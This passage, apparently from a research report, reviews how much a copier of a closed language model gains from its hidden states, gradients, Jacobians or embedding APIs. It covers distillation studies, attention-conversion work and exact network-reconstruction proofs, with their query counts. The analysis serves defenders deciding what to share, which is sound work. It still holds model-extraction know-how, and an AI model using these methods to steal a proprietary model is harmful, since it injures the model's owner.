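Researchers have tested hidden-layer losses on decoder-only models, the type behind current chatbots. A few started the student from random weights, which is closer to a thief's position, and the extra loss added almost nothing to logit distillation. Most built the student from the teacher's own weights, which a thief can't do. The extra loss added two or three points for some of these students, and it was nearly essential when researchers replaced the attention steps of a model they already had.

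### Students that start from random weights

Guigon and colleagues at Google DeepMind believe theirs is the first open study of hidden-layer distillation in decoder-only models trained from scratch. Their teacher has 3.4 billion parameters and was trained on 106 billion tokens of English web text from the C4 dataset. The students have 123 million and 735 million parameters and share the teacher's tokenizer and general design.

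Both students trained on far more tokens than the common rule of thumb suggests, which is 20 per parameter, or about 2 billion and 14 billion tokens. Guigon and colleagues gave them compute for up to 108 billion and 168 billion, because companies often overtrain a small model that they expect to run many times.

They trained each student in four ways, with the same number of arithmetic operations for each:

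- Text only, where the student learns to predict the next token of C4.
- Logit distillation, where 70% or 90% of the loss comes from the teacher's probabilities and the rest from the next token.
- A joint method, which adds a small term for the squared error between the middle layers of the two models.
- A sequential method, which spends the first 1% to 5% of the compute on matching the middle layers and the rest on logit distillation.

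They also varied the learning rate, the temperature and the loss weights, and their tables list 126 training runs in all. The table below shows, for each method, the run that predicted C4 text best. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln q(y) over the tokens y of a text, so lower is better. The other rows are error rates on standard tests of common sense, simple science and word prediction. Each pair lists the smaller student first.

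| Test | Teacher | Text only | Logit distillation | Joint | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, log-perplexity | 2.397 | 3.063 / 2.639 | 3.005 / 2.609 | 3.005 / 2.608 | 3.000 / 2.607 |
| Wikitext, log-perplexity | 2.203 | 3.062 / 2.453 | 2.984 / 2.406 | 2.938 / 2.438 | 2.875 / 2.422 |
| HellaSwag, error | 31.9% | 64.4% / 44.0% | 62.2% / 42.8% | 63.0% / 43.0% | 62.6% / 42.6% |
| PIQA, error | 22.5% | 33.8% / 26.1% | 32.1% / 25.6% | 32.3% / 25.1% | 32.2% / 26.1% |
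| ARC-Easy, error | 33.9% | 52.9% / 41.6% | 50.5% / 40.2% | 50.5% / 41.5% | 51.9% / 40.9% |
| WinoGrande, error | 36.5% | 44.0% / 42.3% | 43.3% / 40.7% | 42.3% / 40.5% | 43.7% / 40.4% |
| LAMBADA, error | 37.7% | 52.7% / 44.5% | 51.3% / 42.3% | 50.5% / 42.5% | 50.7% / 42.8% |

Training on the teacher's probabilities helped on every test, but matching its middle layer didn't help consistently. Excluding C4, the table compares each hidden-layer method with logit distillation 12 times. The sequential method won four and lost eight, while the joint method won five, lost six and tied one.

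The largest difference was on Wikitext for the small student, where the sequential method scored 2.875 and logit distillation 2.984. But another logit-distilled run that was only slightly worse on C4 scored 2.906 on Wikitext, and comparing against it removes most of the sequential method's lead.

The sequential method slightly improved prediction of C4 text. Of its 48 runs, 44 had a lower log-perplexity than the logit-distilled run with the same settings, three matched it to three decimal places and one was worse by 0.001. With the best settings, the method lowered log-perplexity by 0.005 for the small student and 0.002 for the larger one, compared with logit distillation. Logit distillation had already lowered it by 0.058 and 0.030 compared with training on text, so the hidden layer added less than a tenth as much.

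The gain was larger where logit distillation did badly. At the lowest learning rate, one logit-distilled version of the small student reached only 3.755, and matching the middle layer first improved this to 3.733. Training on text alone at the same learning rate reached 3.458, so a researcher who tried only these distillation settings could have reported that hidden layers help, even though the student would have done much better without a teacher.

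Guigon and colleagues think matching the middle layer may give the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn. This would explain why the gain shrinks when logit distillation works well, and why it appears in log-perplexity, which responds to tiny improvements in prediction, but not in the coarser tests.

### Why earlier papers found more

The new results seem to contradict many earlier papers that reported steady gains, and Guigon and colleagues offer several explanations. Most earlier researchers trained each student on the same number of tokens, even though some hidden-layer losses need more computation per token. They mostly worked with encoders such as BERT or with encoder–decoder models, often after pretraining, when the student's and teacher's hidden states had already formed. They rarely tuned the logit baseline as carefully as their own method.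 A technique for image classifiers with a few million parameters might also need more substantial changes to work well in a transformer with nearly a billion.

Not all of these explanations imply that hidden states are safer to share. A copier with a capped number of teacher tokens cares more about tokens than compute, and the sequential method uses slightly more tokens here. Its hidden-layer phase takes little compute per token, so 5% of the small student's compute covers about 12 billion tokens. The student therefore trains on roughly 115 billion tokens in total instead of 108 billion, unless it uses the same text in both phases.

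The point about pretraining is more worrying for a company with a closed model. A real copier would start from a strong open model whose hidden states pretraining has already shaped, so their student would be more like those in the earlier papers than like a randomly initialized one. Weak baselines, by contrast, would make hidden states look more useful than they are for any copier.

The effect could be larger than the study found, given the study's limits. Guigon and colleagues matched only one layer, because full hidden states take up so much storage. They didn't tune the projector or the hidden-layer phase. They also lacked the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they relied on the consistent direction of the C4 gain. They used one teacher and two students, each with fewer than a billion parameters. All the training was pretraining, so the study didn't test reasoning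 traces or conversations, which people copying frontier models mostly want.

The amount of data may matter more than any of these. The image experiments found that hidden layers helped most when training data was scarce, but Guigon and colleagues' students had 12 to 54 times as much data as the rule of thumb recommends. The research grant in the earlier example was 100 million teacher tokens, less than a thousandth of the small student's budget, and their study doesn't show what hidden states would do for a copier with so little data. G could therefore be close to 1 with as much data as their students had and considerably higher when data is scarce.

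### Students cut from the teacher

The clearest recent gain for a decoder-only model comes from a short demonstration in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes DMI-Lib, a tool that records a model's hidden states while it runs. To show that the recordings are useful, the researchers trained student models on them.

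Their teacher was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, which they first fine-tuned on half of HellaSwag. Each question in HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four continuations, so guessing scores 25%. They made students of 9, 18 and 24 layers by copying layers from the fine-tuned teacher, trained them on the same half and tested them on the other. The hidden-state loss was the squared error between matched layers after normalisation. The students were as wide as the teacher, so they needed no projector.

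| Training | 9 layers | 18 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after copying the layers | 26.0% | 26.5% | 41.8% |
| Correct answers only | 29.5% | 43.0% | 57.2% |
| Logit distillation | 33.8% | 52.2% | 62.8% |
| Logit distillation and hidden states | 36.2% | 55.1% | 64.8% |

The teacher's probabilities added four to nine points, and hidden states added another two to three at every student size. The teacher scored 77.0%, 12 points above even the largest student. These results come from a single test with no repeated runs, and every student had the same amount of training data, so G can't be calculated from them.

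NVIDIA had studied the same choice more thoroughly two years earlier. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) introduced Minitron, a method for making small models from a large one. It prunes the parts of the large model that seem to matter least, then uses distillation to recover the lost performance. The researchers pruned Nemotron-4 from 15 billion parameters to about 8 billion and 4 billion.

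They tried matching the embeddings and several points inside the layers, with a shared linear projector for the difference in width. The size of the hidden-state loss differed greatly from that of the logit loss, so they recalculated its weight during training:

L = L_text + L_logits + α L_hidden, where α = L_logits / L_hidden

For example, if the logit loss is 0.4 and the hidden-state loss is 200, α is 0.002, so both terms contribute 0.4. This avoids the badly chosen weights that may have made hidden-state losses perform worse in other experiments.

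Even so, they found that training on hidden states helped only when the student had lost many of the teacher's layers. Their final students kept all 32 layers but used narrower vectors, and were trained on the logits alone. They recommend training on hidden states and embeddings only when the student has significantly fewer layers than the teacher. This agrees with the Qwen3-8B test, where the students had lost between a third and three quarters of their layers. When every layer is kept, each one still receives roughly the same kind of input it was trained on, so the student needs less guidance on its intermediate steps.

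Later work has mostly distilled from logits alone. Examples include *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), *Minitron-SSM* (2025), which prunes a model that only partly relies on attention, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which makes a smaller model for Polish. Ghita and colleagues also used only the output layer to train their student models for finance, partly because it was simpler to implement.

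These developers could read every hidden state of their teachers and still chose not to use them. Their choice is weaker evidence that hidden states are worth little than it would be if their students had started from random weights, because a pruned student already has much of the teacher's internal structure and has less to gain from learning it again. A copier without the teacher's weights might gain more from hidden states.

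### A weak baseline can create a gain

Kovalev and Tikhomirov (2025), in *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models*, show how much the result can depend on the baseline. They removed the two least important of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers, repaired the model with many different losses, and scored each version by its average over seven tests of knowledge, translation, summarising and copying text.

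The original model scored 0.636, and removing the layers lowered this to 0.608. Training on hidden states alone raised the score to between 0.623 and 0.625, and the best combination of hidden states and logits reached 0.626. Training on outputs alone gave scores from 0.608 (no recovery) to 0.624, depending on how the KL divergence was computed.

Hidden states seem to recover most of the lost quality compared with the worst output-only version, but they add only 0.002 compared with the best one. A paper that tried a single KL loss could have reported either result, depending on which loss it used.

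Kovalev and Tikhomirov then repeated the cycle of removing a layer and repairing the model until 28 layers were left. This student had 2.47 billion parameters and scored 0.574. Pruning the same number of layers without repair left scores below 0.18, so the distillation mattered. But Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller open model from the same family, scored 0.601. A copier who can download a good open model of the right size may gain nothing from a student like this one, even with access to the teacher's weights and hidden states.

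### Replacing attention with something cheaper

Hidden-state matching has worked best in a different kind of project, converting a trained transformer to another architecture. Ordinary attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because each token is compared with all the earlier ones. Linear-attention and recurrent models instead keep a fixed-size summary of the earlier text and update it with each token. Training a large model of this type from scratch can take trillions of tokens, so researchers replace the attention steps of an existing transformer and keep the rest.

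Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They copied every weight that had a counterpart in the new model, including most of the weights of the attention steps themselves. The training then had three stages:

- Each new attention replacement learns to produce the same output vectors as the teacher's attention step beside it, using squared error and about 100 million tokens.
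- The whole student learns the teacher's probabilities through the KL divergence, using 250 to 700 million tokens.
- The student trains on longer texts without the teacher, using about 100 million tokens.

Goldstein and colleagues put the total at 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of what the original models needed, and the cost of converting the 72-billion-parameter model at under $2,000. The table uses their figures to compare this with other conversions of models with up to 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question. The relative score is (student − 25%) / (teacher − 25%), so 100% means the student kept all of the teacher's ability and 0% means it is guessing.

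| Conversion | Tokens | Relative MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| SUPRA | 100 billion | 22% |
| Llamba | 8 to 12 billion | 84% |
| MOHAWK | 3 to 5 billion | Below 0% |
| RADLADS | 350 to 700 million | 92% |
| LoLCATs, without ordinary attention | 40 million | Below 0% |

Several of these methods train the student to match the teacher's internals before training it on the teacher's outputs. According to *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?* (2025), MOHAWK aligns the student's attention maps with the teacher's in stages. *LoLA* (2025) describes how LoLCATs trains a small new component to reproduce the output of the teacher's attention while the rest of the model is frozen. LoLCATs then fine-tunes the whole model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. It used by far the fewest tokens, but its student lost the ability to answer the exam questions unless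 it kept ordinary attention over the most recent tokens.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of hidden states, because the methods also differ in their teachers, architectures and data. Goldstein and colleagues' own experiments come closer to isolating it. When they skipped the first stage and trained only on the teacher's probabilities, the student was much worse. Its loss levelled off at a higher value, and longer training didn't help. In the runs they tried, logit distillation never reached the full method's scores. On that evidence, G has no finite value at those scores for this kind of student, because no finite number of tokens can go in its numerator.

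This is the strongest result for hidden-layer losses in large language models. It resembles the repair of a pruned image classifier using 100 images, because in both cases each new part had a small, precisely defined function in an otherwise complete network.

### Why the savings don't reach a thief

A thief with access only to hidden states would need to train much more of the model. Goldstein and colleagues believe that most of a transformer's knowledge lies in its feed-forward steps and embeddings, and the converted models inherited both. Attention holds a fairly small share of the weights. In Nemotron-4 15B, it accounts for about 23% of the weights outside the embeddings, based on the dimensions that Muralidharan and colleagues give.

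Goldstein and colleagues also tried starting the attention weights from random values. The student was consistently worse but still did surprisingly well, which supports their view of where the knowledge is stored. They don't report results for a student whose feed-forward steps also started from random values, which would have been much closer to a thief's starting point.

The Minitron experiments show the benefit of starting a student with weights from its teacher. After training on about 1.8 billion tokens, the KL divergence between student and teacher was 0.37 for the best 8-billion-parameter pruned model and 2.34 for a model of similar size that started from random weights. In a longer comparison, Muralidharan and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models with and without the teacher's weights.

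| Starting weights | Learns from | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Text | 150 billion | 46.2% | 24.4% |
| Random | Text | 400 billion | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Inherited | Text | 150 billion | 50.9% | 24.6% |
| Inherited | Teacher's probabilities | 100 billion | 51.0% | 37.8% |

The first, third and fourth rows used equal compute. Only the student with both the inherited weights and the teacher's probabilities did much better than guessing on MMLU, so neither the teacher's weights nor more text was enough alone. The table omits random weights trained on the teacher's probabilities, the combination closest to a thief's. The well-known claim that Minitron needs up to 40 times fewer training tokens compares 94 billion tokens for the pruned model with 3.8 trillion for an older model trained from scratch. It therefore measures the combined effect of the inherited weights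 and the teacher's probabilities, without a hidden-state loss.

Inheritance also makes the hidden states easier to use, because a student cut from the teacher starts out with hidden states in roughly the teacher's coordinates. In the conversions, each new attention step receives the teacher's vectors as input during the first stage. An outsider's student would first need something like a projector to map between its coordinates and the teacher's.

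In two of the conversions, a small student learned from a much larger teacher, which is close to the case of a copier who starts from an open model. A converted 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.7% on MMLU after learning from Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 83.4%. A converted student that learned from the ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.2%, and that model itself scored 71.7%. Llamba, with 8 billion parameters, learned first from a Llama model of its own size, which scored 68.0%, and then from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 82.3%. Llamba scored 61.0%.

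On this exam, neither student matched an ordinary model of its own size, let alone the larger teacher. A few hundred million tokens were enough to preserve an ability already in the student's inherited weights, but they added little knowledge from a stronger model. The Qwen student improved by one to two points on some other tests. The change of architecture also confounds both results, because it lowers accuracy somewhat regardless of the teacher.

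The first stage of the conversion work should still concern a company that is thinking of sharing hidden states, because it treats each attention step as a separate problem with known inputs and outputs. An outsider who could read the vectors before and after every step would have the same kind of training data, which is much more informative than the output of a single layer. None of these papers tried to rebuild the feed-forward steps this way from random weights, so how many tokens it would take is unknown. The earlier result that it hardly matters which layers a student matches is therefore only weak evidence that giving access to all of them at once is safe.

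Newer conversion methods still start from the teacher's weights. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) adapts the RADLADS procedure to models that keep some ordinary attention, and it also begins by copying the teacher's attention weights into the new layers.

### A hidden-state loss that stopped helping

Developers also train small models on a large model's hidden states to make the large model run faster. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which takes less time than generating them one by one. The draft model has to imitate the large model closely, because every wrong prediction wastes computation.

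EAGLE, a draft method from 2024, trained the draft to predict the large model's last hidden state for the next token, with one loss term for that vector and another for the token itself. Its successor, EAGLE-3, from 2025, dropped the hidden-state term. EAGLE-3's developers had found that extra training data did little for the original method, and they attributed this to requiring the draft to reproduce the hidden state. Without that requirement, the draft continued to improve with more data.

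The image experiments showed the same pattern. A hidden-state loss trains a small network to match the teacher's intermediate values. This helps when the network has few examples, but with many, it could do better by learning its own way to predict the right token. If the pattern also holds for full-sized students, hidden states would be most useful to a copier whose access the owner has tightly limited.

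Drafts are only an analogy for theft, though, because a draft is not an independent copy. EAGLE-3 dropped the loss on hidden states but still gives the draft hidden states from several layers of the large model as input. Yu, Xiong and colleagues note that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, recently added a way to read out hidden states for this purpose. The draft needs these hidden states whenever it generates text, so anyone who took the draft without the large model would have a small network without its main source of information.

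## Matching Jacobians and gradients

Besides hidden states, a company could give outsiders the derivatives of its model's outputs with respect to the input. Interpretability researchers use these derivatives to find which parts of an input affect the answer, and a copier can use them as extra training data.

### What a slope is worth

Suppose a teacher computes f(x) = 3x + 1 and a copier knows only that the function is a straight line. A query at x = 2 returns 7, but infinitely many lines pass through (2, 7). The copier could identify the right one by querying a second point or by learning the slope at x = 2, because only one line passes through (2, 7) with slope 3.

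Gradients save more queries as the number of inputs grows. A linear function of d inputs, f(x) = w · x + b, has d + 1 unknown numbers, and each output reveals at most one of them. The gradient, the list of derivatives with respect to each input, is w. One query that returns both the output and the gradient therefore reveals as much as d + 1 ordinary queries, or 785 for an MNIST image with 784 pixels. The answer is also 785 times as long, so a company that limits the number of queries but not the size of each answer would not notice how much it had revealed.

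A model with d inputs and k outputs has one gradient per output. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian J, a table with k rows and d columns whose entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. A backward pass, the computation used to train neural networks, takes a list v of weights for the outputs and returns vᵀJ, called the vector–Jacobian product. If J has the rows (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0), then v = (1, 0) gives the first row, and v = (1, −1) gives (1, −3, 1), which shows how each input affects the difference between the two outputs. Computing the full Jacobian this way takes k backward passes, one per row.

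The size of the Jacobian depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. A student can therefore match the Jacobian of a much wider teacher without a projector, as long as both models take the same inputs.

### Training on values and slopes

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add the derivatives to the usual loss:

Σᵢ [ ℓ(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ)) + ℓ₁(∇S(xᵢ), ∇T(xᵢ)) ]

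Here T is the teacher, S is the student, and ℓ and ℓ₁ measure the errors in the outputs and the derivatives. Sobolev training is named after Sobolev spaces, where the distance between two functions includes the difference between their derivatives. If the Jacobian J is too large to compute, the method draws a random vector v for each example and matches only vᵀJ.

In theory, a copier needs fewer points if it also gets the slope at each one. A cubic polynomial has four coefficients, so a copier needs its values at four points, or its values and slopes at two. A ReLU network with d inputs consists of many linear pieces, each with d + 1 coefficients, so slopes would cut the number of points by a factor of d + 1 if the pieces were independent. The pieces aren't independent, because the same weights shape many of them, and Czarnecki and colleagues offer this argument only as an intuition.

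They tested the method on seven standard mathematical functions, with 20, 100 and 10,000 training points. On six of them, training on slopes reduced the test error significantly, often by orders of magnitude. The effect was strongest with few points but remained with 10,000. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small ripples, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the surrounding area. With enough points, training on slopes helped there too.

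They also distilled agents that play three Atari games into smaller networks. Students trained on derivatives imitated the teacher's choice of action more closely, especially with little data, though the gap was small on Pong. The experiment measured only agreement with the teacher, not game scores, so it doesn't show whether these students also played better.

### Limited images

G can be estimated from the numbers Srinivas and Fleuret (2018) report in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*. Their teacher was a nine-layer classifier that scored 64.8% on CIFAR-100, and the student had four layers. To save computation, they matched the gradient of only the correct class's output. The last column is an estimate, interpolated from their numbers on a logarithmic scale.

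| Images per class | Labels only | Labels and outputs | Labels, outputs and Jacobians | Images per class that labels and outputs would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 12.1% | 13.8% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 13.9% | 27.0% | 33.4% | 9.5 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 39.6% | 21 |
| 50 | 37.6% | 46.5% | 49.5% | 80 |
| 100 | 44.9% | 50.9% | 52.4% | 150 |
| 500 (full set) | 54.3% | 56.7% | 54.6% | 280 |

Compared with output matching, G is about two with 5 or 10 images per class and 1.5 with 100. With the full set it falls below one, so matching the Jacobian made the student worse. For each image, the gradient of one output has 3,072 numbers, while the outputs have 100 in total. Each answer was therefore about 30 times as large, but the number of images needed fell by half at best. This is another reason to distrust the argument from bits.

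In a second experiment, an untrained student learned to recognise indoor scenes with help from an ImageNet teacher. Adding a Jacobian-matching loss to the other losses raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points. A student of the same design that had already trained on ImageNet scored 4 to 15 points higher than every version of the first student without any teacher, so pretraining helped far more than matching Jacobians.

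### Slopes from outputs alone

A copier doesn't always need the owner to supply derivatives. Srinivas and Fleuret show that matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs has nearly the same effect as matching Jacobians. Let D = T − S be the gap between the teacher's output and the student's, and add random noise ξ with mean zero and standard deviation σ to every input. If both networks are roughly straight over such short distances, then

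D(x + ξ) ≈ D(x) + ξ · ∇D(x)

Squaring this and averaging over the noise removes the cross term, because ξ is as likely to point one way as the other. What remains is

D(x)² + σ² ‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖²

The first term is ordinary output matching and the second is Jacobian matching, with a weight set by the size of the noise.

In the line example, a student that has learned 2x + 3 also returns 7 at x = 2, so the output-matching loss at that point is zero. At x = 2.1 the teacher returns 7.3 and the student 7.2. The squared error is 0.01, which equals 0.1² times the squared difference in slopes.

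Someone who can query a model freely can get part of the gradient signal from its outputs, but this takes many queries. Estimating a full gradient means changing one input dimension at a time, which takes one extra query per dimension, or 3,072 for a CIFAR image. Adding random noise to the whole input takes one extra query but measures the slope in only one random direction. The outputs also need enough decimal places to show a tiny change.

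According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks through model explanations, attackers without suitable data estimate the teacher's gradients from repeated output queries. The MEGEX attack instead reads the gradients from explanations the owner provides, and under its assumptions the student gets the same update as it would with full access to the teacher. So for image classifiers, withholding gradients means that copying takes more queries, but doesn't prevent it.

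### Rebuilding a small network exactly

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove how large the difference in queries can be. They consider a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h ReLU units:

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ · x, 0)

Each unit is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. It stays constant until the input crosses a boundary where a unit switches, and there it changes by that unit's wᵢAᵢ, up to sign. For example, the gradient of f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) + 3 max(x₂, 0) is (0, 3) at (−1, 1) and (2, 3) at (1, 1). The difference, (2, 0), gives the first unit's weights.

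The algorithm picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find two nearby points with different gradients. It repeats the search for each unit, then works out the signs from a few more outputs. With high probability, the copied model computes exactly the same function as the original.

This takes on the order of h log h queries that return both gradients and outputs. With outputs alone, a copier needs at least about dh queries, because the network has dh + h parameters and each output is a single number. For d = 784 inputs and h = 100 hidden units, ignoring constants, that is roughly 460 queries with gradients and 78,400 without.

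Milli and colleagues also trained copies of real classifiers by matching outputs with and without gradients. The saving shrank as the models became more complex:

| Teacher | Reduction in queries |
|---|---|
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1,000 times |
| Two-layer or convolutional network, MNIST | 100 times |
| The same convolutional design, CIFAR-10 | At least 100 times |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 times |

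The copy of the MNIST convolutional network, for example, reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 output queries. These savings are far larger than the factor of two in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment. One likely reason is that the copies in the table had the same design as their teachers and could in principle match every slope, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret's four-layer student couldn't fully reproduce its nine-layer teacher. When Milli and colleagues used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little, although using a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18 still took ten times fewer queries with gradients.

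The gap between gradient and output queries was wider when the inputs were noise images instead of real digits. A copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but only 71% with 10,000 output queries. Gradients may therefore be most useful to a copier who doesn't know what data the model is meant for, though someone copying a chatbot usually does.

### Why the proof stops short of transformers

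The reconstruction proof requires a network whose gradient stays constant between jumps. In a transformer, the attention weights come from a softmax and change smoothly with the input, so the gradient changes almost everywhere and no jump isolates a single unit. The proof also requires the rows Aᵢ to be linearly independent, which is impossible when there are more hidden units than inputs. A transformer's feed-forward step usually has several times more hidden units than inputs. The proof covers only one hidden layer, and Milli and colleagues left open whether it extends to two.

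Theorists have only recently found ways to recover attention from chosen queries. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) reports no known earlier guarantee for softmax attention or transformers. Its algorithm recovers one attention head, a single set of attention weights and values, with a number of queries proportional to d², where d is now the width of the token vectors. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) extends this to H heads with 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, as in BERT's base version, that is about 28 million queries for one layer, although heads with a simpler structure might need fewer.

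These queries are arbitrary lists of real numbers, which a customer who can send only text cannot submit. The theorem also assumes exact outputs. Kim and Kim show that, under some conditions, small errors in the outputs cause proportionally small errors in the recovered weights, but the ratio between the two has no general upper limit. Both results count output queries, so they don't show how many fewer queries a copier with gradients would need. Zhao and colleagues consider current theory unable to quantify the fundamental limits of model extraction, which still seems right for transformers with many layers.

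### Obstacles in a language model

A language model has no derivative with respect to its text because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't change by small amounts. Researchers can instead differentiate with respect to the tokens' embedding vectors, but these have the teacher's width and coordinates, so the student again needs something like a projector or the teacher's own embedding table. If both models use the same tokenizer, researchers can also represent each token as a list of weights over the vocabulary, with a one for the token itself and zeros elsewhere, and differentiate with respect to those weights. The derivatives then show the effect of mixing in a little of any other token, and they mean the same thing in both models.

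The full Jacobian is also enormous. With a text of 1,000 tokens, vectors of 8,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, the derivatives of the next token's logits with respect to all the embeddings come to 1,000 × 8,000 × 100,000, or 800 billion numbers, for a single prediction. Because the logits have only 8,000 degrees of freedom, 8,000 backward passes would determine the whole Jacobian, but that is still far too many for ordinary training. A single vector–Jacobian product has eight million numbers, the same as one layer's hidden states for the whole text.

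Training on gradients also requires second derivatives. A copier can store the teacher's gradients like any other label, but the loss includes the student's own gradient. Each training step must differentiate that gradient with respect to every weight in the student, which takes more computation and memory than ordinary training.

Jacobian matching can also fail. In Srinivas and Fleuret's scene-recognition experiment, training didn't reduce the Jacobian loss of their deep networks at all, and they suspected that the second-order signal faded as it passed through the layers. They switched to Jacobians of attention maps inside the network. Training reduced that loss by 26% when they matched the student's second layer, but by only 1% when they matched its eighth. A language model with dozens of layers could have the same problem.

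### Evidence from language models

The closest published test is from 2022. Wang, Li and Sun (2022), in *Gradient Knowledge Distillation for Pre-trained Language Models*, distilled a 12-layer BERT into students with six layers. For each token j, they took the gradient g of the model's highest class probability with respect to that token's embedding, and matched its direction:

Σⱼ ‖ g_S,ⱼ/‖g_S,ⱼ‖ − g_T,ⱼ/‖g_T,ⱼ‖ ‖²

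To make the gradients comparable, they copied the teacher's embedding table into the student and froze it, which a thief without the teacher's weights couldn't do. They also had to turn off dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training, because it biases the student's gradients.

| Training | Average of five GLUE scores | Correlation of word importance with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
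| Logit distillation | 83.1 | 31.2 |
| Logits and hidden states | 83.2 | 31.6 |
| Logits and embedding gradients | 83.5 | 49.7 |
| Logits, hidden states and both kinds of gradient | 83.7 | 53.5 |
| Teacher | 85.0 | 100 |

The last student also matched gradients with respect to hidden states. This raised the average by only 0.4 to 0.6 points over logit distillation, but it had a much greater effect on which words the student relied on, as measured by correlations on one task, sentiment classification. Matching gradients might therefore help someone who wants a copy for rehearsing attacks, since many attacks follow the gradient, but it would add little for someone who wants a capable model. Wang and colleagues used the full training sets, so their results don't give G.

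No paper since 2025 appears to train a decoder-only language model to match a teacher's gradients. *Latent-MOPD* (2026) uses a "Jacobian lens", which converts a middle layer into the coordinates of the last one, but only to examine students after training. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) guides student translation models with maps of how much each source word contributed to the teacher's translation. Maps based on attention weights helped more than those based on gradients. The maps all came from the teacher's finished translations, so they may have revealed part of the answer to the students.

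Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, come closest to testing the noise method on language models. Early in training, they replaced each input token with a blend of vocabulary items, gave the blend to both teacher and student, and trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Random blends lowered the loss of a 135-million-parameter student by 0.015 on average, nearly as much as the 0.017 improvement from distillation over training on text. Blending neighbouring tokens worked best, lowering the loss by 0.025 for that student and by 0.020 for one with half a billion parameters.

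The students did not learn the teacher's slopes, however. Cai and colleagues measured how each model's predictions shifted after a small step in the direction of the noise, and the shifts in student and teacher had a correlation of at most about 0.03. Drawing separate noise for the two models also worked just as well. In the squared-error version of the noise argument, separate noise replaces the Jacobian-matching term with

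σ² ‖∇T(x)‖² + σ² ‖∇S(x)‖²

This pushes the student's slopes towards zero instead of towards the teacher's. The gain must therefore come from something else, and Cai and colleagues suggest that noisy targets stop the student from fitting unstable details of the teacher's predictions. The straight-line approximation is most accurate for very small noise, but such noise barely changed the teacher's predictions and helped less.

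Other models can also imitate outputs well without having similar Jacobians. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) compares the Jacobians of the image generator SDXL-Lightning with those of SDXL-Base, the model it imitates, which takes more steps. It finds 16 outliers among 100 prompts, with no obvious pattern.

Perturbing the inputs can also require many more teacher tokens. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues made 16 passes over the same 262 million tokens, and noise still lowered the loss by about 0.02. But if the noise is new on every pass, like the random flips and crops of the CIFAR images, the noisy half of the training needs another 2.1 billion teacher tokens, bringing the total to about nine times what ordinary distillation needs.

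An outsider couldn't send blended tokens through a text interface anyway. The nearest equivalent is to replace some words with random ones. When Cai and colleagues randomly replaced 15% of the tokens in both models' inputs, the gain was only 0.003, about the smallest difference their evaluation could detect.

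## Copying encoders through embedding APIs

No company appears to sell the hidden states of a closed frontier model, but several sell embeddings, which are similar. OpenAI and Cohere sell embeddings of text, and Clarifai sells embeddings of images. Customers use these vectors for search or as input to a classifier. Many text encoders compute an embedding by averaging the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens. Researchers have copied several encoders by training student models to return the same vectors. These experiments are the closest real test of what outsiders can do with a closed model's internal activations.

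### Why a vector teaches more than a label

Suppose a company adds a final layer to an image encoder to sort pictures into ten classes. For each picture, a customer who gets only the label receives at most 3.3 bits, one who gets the probabilities receives ten numbers, and one who gets the embedding typically receives 512 or 2,048 numbers.

Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, measured how much this helps a copier. Their teacher was an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 images by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. It had learned to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one. They trained one copy on the teacher's vectors and another on labels from a classifier built on the teacher. They tested each encoder by freezing it and training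 a linear layer on top for each task.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Copy trained on vectors | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Copy trained on labels | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |

The vectors helped most with house numbers, probably because labels for ten kinds of animals and vehicles contain little information about digits.

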